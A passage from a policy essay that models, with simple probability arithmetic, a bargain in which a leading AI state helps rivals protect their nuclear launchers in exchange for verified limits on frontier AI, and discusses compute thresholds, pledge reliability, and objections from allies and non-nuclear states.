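Honest help without a pledge leaves only 0.5%. But suppose there is a probability *b* that the help contains a backdoor and that the donor uses it to expose every launcher at once. The risk is then

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *h*

This equals 3.6% when *b* is about 3.1%, so help is better than the pledge only if the chance of an exploited backdoor is below about 3%. Sealed electronics from a rival would probably not meet that standard, but netting easily would, as would a warning that the recipient had confirmed for itself.

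The threshold depends heavily on how reliable the pledge is. If the pledge is 50% reliable, help is better as long as *b* is below about 18%. If the pledge is 98% reliable, *b* has to be below about 0.2%, and once the pledge is more than 98.6% reliable, even perfectly honest help does worse. Few pledges between rivals are likely to stay that reliable for long. A donor with a 99% chance of keeping its word in any one year has about a 90% chance of keeping it for ten years and an 82% chance for twenty.

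Assuming that the donor will certainly attack if nothing holds it back exaggerates the risks but doesn't affect the comparison. If the chance of an attempt without a pledge were only one in a hundred, all the risks would be a hundred times smaller and the threshold for *b* would stay the same. The calculation does leave out one advantage of help: an attacker who expects to fail is less likely to try.

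### Giving both

A donor could also give help and a pledge together. The recipient would then lose everything only if the donor broke its word and the strike also succeeded, through a backdoor or otherwise. The risk is

(1 − *k*) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *h*]

With a 90% reliable pledge and a 3% chance of a backdoor, the combined risk is about 0.35%, roughly a tenth of the risk with either the pledge or the help alone. Even with a 10% chance of a backdoor, the combined risk is only about 1%. Adding help to a pledge reduces the risk as long as *b* is below about 36%, a much easier standard to meet than 3%.

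A donor that plans to break its pledge is probably more likely than others to have hidden a backdoor in the equipment, but these figures assume it is not. If every such donor had hidden one, the combined risk would be 10%, almost three times the risk with the pledge alone. So a recipient with a fairly good pledge should add only the kinds of help that would protect it even if an enemy supplied them.

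Help can also make the pledge more reliable. In a model in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a state that would like to attack keeps its pledge only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from attacking. The paper expresses doubt that a damaged reputation would be enough to restrain a state with an overwhelming AI lead. Help reduces the gain by making an attack less likely to succeed. If disarming the recipient would be worth 100 to the donor, and damage from retaliation is ignored, an attempt with a 36% chance of success is worth 36, so the penalty has to be at least 36. With a 0.5% chance, a penalty of 0.5 would be enough.

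The same paper explains why an expensive gift would prove little about the donor's intentions. A state that plans to attack later would gain even more from avoiding an early war than a peaceful state would, so it would gladly pay for the gift and wait. Survivability assistance can work without proving anything about intentions, so a few accurate pages on hiding missile trucks could do more than $10 billion of ordinary aid.

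*Demonstrating Restraint* also considers what it calls foreclosure guarantees, which would make it impossible for the United States to destroy a rival even if it wanted to. One version would guarantee that no American AI system could help with such an attack. To believe it, a rival would have to examine every advanced system it knew about, rule out secret ones, and be confident that today's systems would not help build successors without the same limits. Survivability assistance guarantees less, but the recipient can judge much of it by examining its own forces rather than the donor's computers.

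### Proving that AI work has stopped

The recipient would have to show that it was keeping to the agreed limits on AI. Scher and colleagues have proposed the best-developed rules for this. They would ban AI training runs that use more than about 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor runs above 10²². They would also require any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the banned level, while 1,600 in a hidden hall would take about 18 days. Inspectors could therefore ignore small groups of chips, but would have to be sure of finding large ones.

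Limits on chips become weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three years would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. A nuclear-armed state would find this hard to accept, because inspectors in its computing centres might see military work, and interviews with its scientists would give spies useful cover. However, the inspectors would have no reason to go near its missiles.

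The value of the recipient's restraint also varies widely. North Korea could promise to forgo frontier AI and give up almost nothing, since it has little prospect of building it. China could plausibly catch up with the United States, so its restraint would be worth far more, and it would demand much more in return. Stafford and Trager's condition on the gap suggests that a bargain would be easiest with a state between these extremes, such as India, which has capable engineers but trails the leaders.

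China might also ask for things unrelated to missiles. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out an argument that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, and would sabotage American AI to prevent this. A secure deterrent would protect China from being disarmed, but not from being outproduced or outmanoeuvred. If Chinese leaders think the main danger is economic or political, they will not give up frontier AI in exchange for help securing their nuclear weapons.

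### If the recipient starts again

A state could accept the help, protect its missiles, and resume its AI programme two years later. The donor could then cut off warning data and spare parts, but it couldn't take back what the recipient had learned. The donor would have gained a two-year delay and strengthened a competitor's deterrent. If McNamara was right that a rival's secure deterrent makes both sides safer, strengthening it isn't entirely a loss, but most governments would still feel cheated.

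Delivering the findings in instalments, much as Kissinger did with France, would help, but the bargain would last better if there were no final instalment. The recipient has less to lose after each instalment and nothing to lose after the last, so if it knows when the help will end, it has a reason to resume AI work then. AI progress makes open-ended help possible, because each improvement in detection gives the donor something new to warn about, and the recipient will keep needing new findings.

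Suppose each year's findings are worth 10 to the recipient, and it values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. All future findings are then worth 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 90. If resuming AI work would be worth 60, the recipient keeps the bargain. But if it thinks there is only a 90% chance each year that the donor will keep helping, future findings are worth 10 × 0.81 / (1 − 0.81), or about 43, and the recipient does better to resume AI work.

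The bargain therefore still depends partly on the donor keeping its promise of future help. Breaking that promise is less dangerous than breaking a promise not to attack, because the recipient's launchers are still as well protected the next day. But they will become easier to destroy as AI improves. Suppose better AI halves the attacker's chance of missing each launcher, from 2% to 1% without help and from 10% to 5% with the old help. The risk of total loss rises to about 61% without help and 7.7% with it. A pledge not to attack that is 90% reliable would reduce the 61% risk to 6.1%, so the old help protects the recipient less than the pledge does, even if it contains no backdoor. The two together leave a risk of about 0.8%.

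A recipient without frontier AI would have trouble noticing that its protection was outdated. It could ask for the right to leave the agreement if the donor failed to deliver a year's findings, but this would not protect it much if rebuilding its AI programme took five years. It could also keep a small, monitored AI programme to test its own defences. This programme would lag behind the donor's, but it might help the recipient notice if the donor had started sending poor advice.

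The donor might want something it could take away if the recipient cheated. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize them if Washington broke its word. Under the same arrangement, a recipient could get computing power for medicine and industry, and would lose access if inspectors found a hidden training run. American policy toward China is moving the other way. Bessent said in November that Washington had curtailed remote access to advanced chips. The threat might also weaken over time, because a recipient that secretly built powerful AI might no longer care about losing access.

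### Allies and neighbours

America's allies would dislike hearing that American experts were advising China on how to hide missiles. The Korea Times reported that Trump's meetings with Xi and Putin in November raised new questions among American allies, even though they achieved little. Japan would object that netting that hides a truck carrying an intercontinental missile can also hide one carrying a shorter-range conventional missile, which China could fire at Japanese air bases. A donor could partly address this objection by concentrating its help on nuclear command systems and missile silos, which would help China less in a conventional war.

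Washington could also tell Japan that a China without frontier AI would be a less dangerous opponent. This is a good argument if China stops, so the order matters. If inspectors confirm the AI limits before Beijing receives the first findings, the allies benefit first. China would object to going first, so the two sides would probably have to begin with small steps that neither would greatly regret.

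The objection from regional rivals is harder to answer. A Pakistani force that could survive an American attack would also be safer from an Indian attack. The donor could give India and Pakistan the same findings on the same day, but if Pakistan's launchers are more exposed, Pakistan would gain more protection and India would lose more of whatever ability it had to destroy them. India might still prefer this to a frightened Pakistan that assembles its weapons early or lets local commanders fire them. But India would want the help limited to protection, and that limit would be harder to enforce if Pakistan built the systems itself, as Russia did with its warhead alarms, because the donor would not see what Pakistan built.

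A joint offer by the United States and China could reduce some of this suspicion. Pakistan distrusts American equipment and India distrusts Chinese equipment, but each donor's engineers could examine what the other supplied. A backdoor would then have to get past a rival's inspectors, unless the two donors had agreed on it. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would already have to cooperate closely to monitor AI chips. Advising third countries about nuclear forces would go much further, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any interest in doing so.

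### Countries without nuclear weapons

Most countries have no nuclear deterrent to protect. Several of them, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and Canada, have substantial AI industries, and the offer gives them no reason to limit them. Their participation could matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also estimate that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Help with deterrents could therefore be only one part of a wider agreement.

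Non-nuclear states would need other benefits, such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They might also value an agreement on accidents. Horowitz suggests one for incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement. About sixty countries have endorsed an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, so there is some interest in common rules, though the declaration does not limit anyone's frontier AI.

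These benefits would not remove the complaint that the offer rewards countries for having nuclear weapons. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, said of the Shenzhen declaration's attitude to international courts that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". Many governments would say the same about an agreement under which Pakistan received help in return for a concession that Brazil was expected to make for nothing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on encouraging states to acquire nuclear weapons also creates a legal difficulty.

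A fixed cut-off date would help. If only states that had nuclear weapons when the offer opened were eligible, no country could qualify by building a bomb afterwards. The treaty also uses a cut-off date to define a nuclear-weapon state. But a government considering a bomb might still expect an exception one day, since India and Pakistan would be getting help with weapons they built after the treaty's date.
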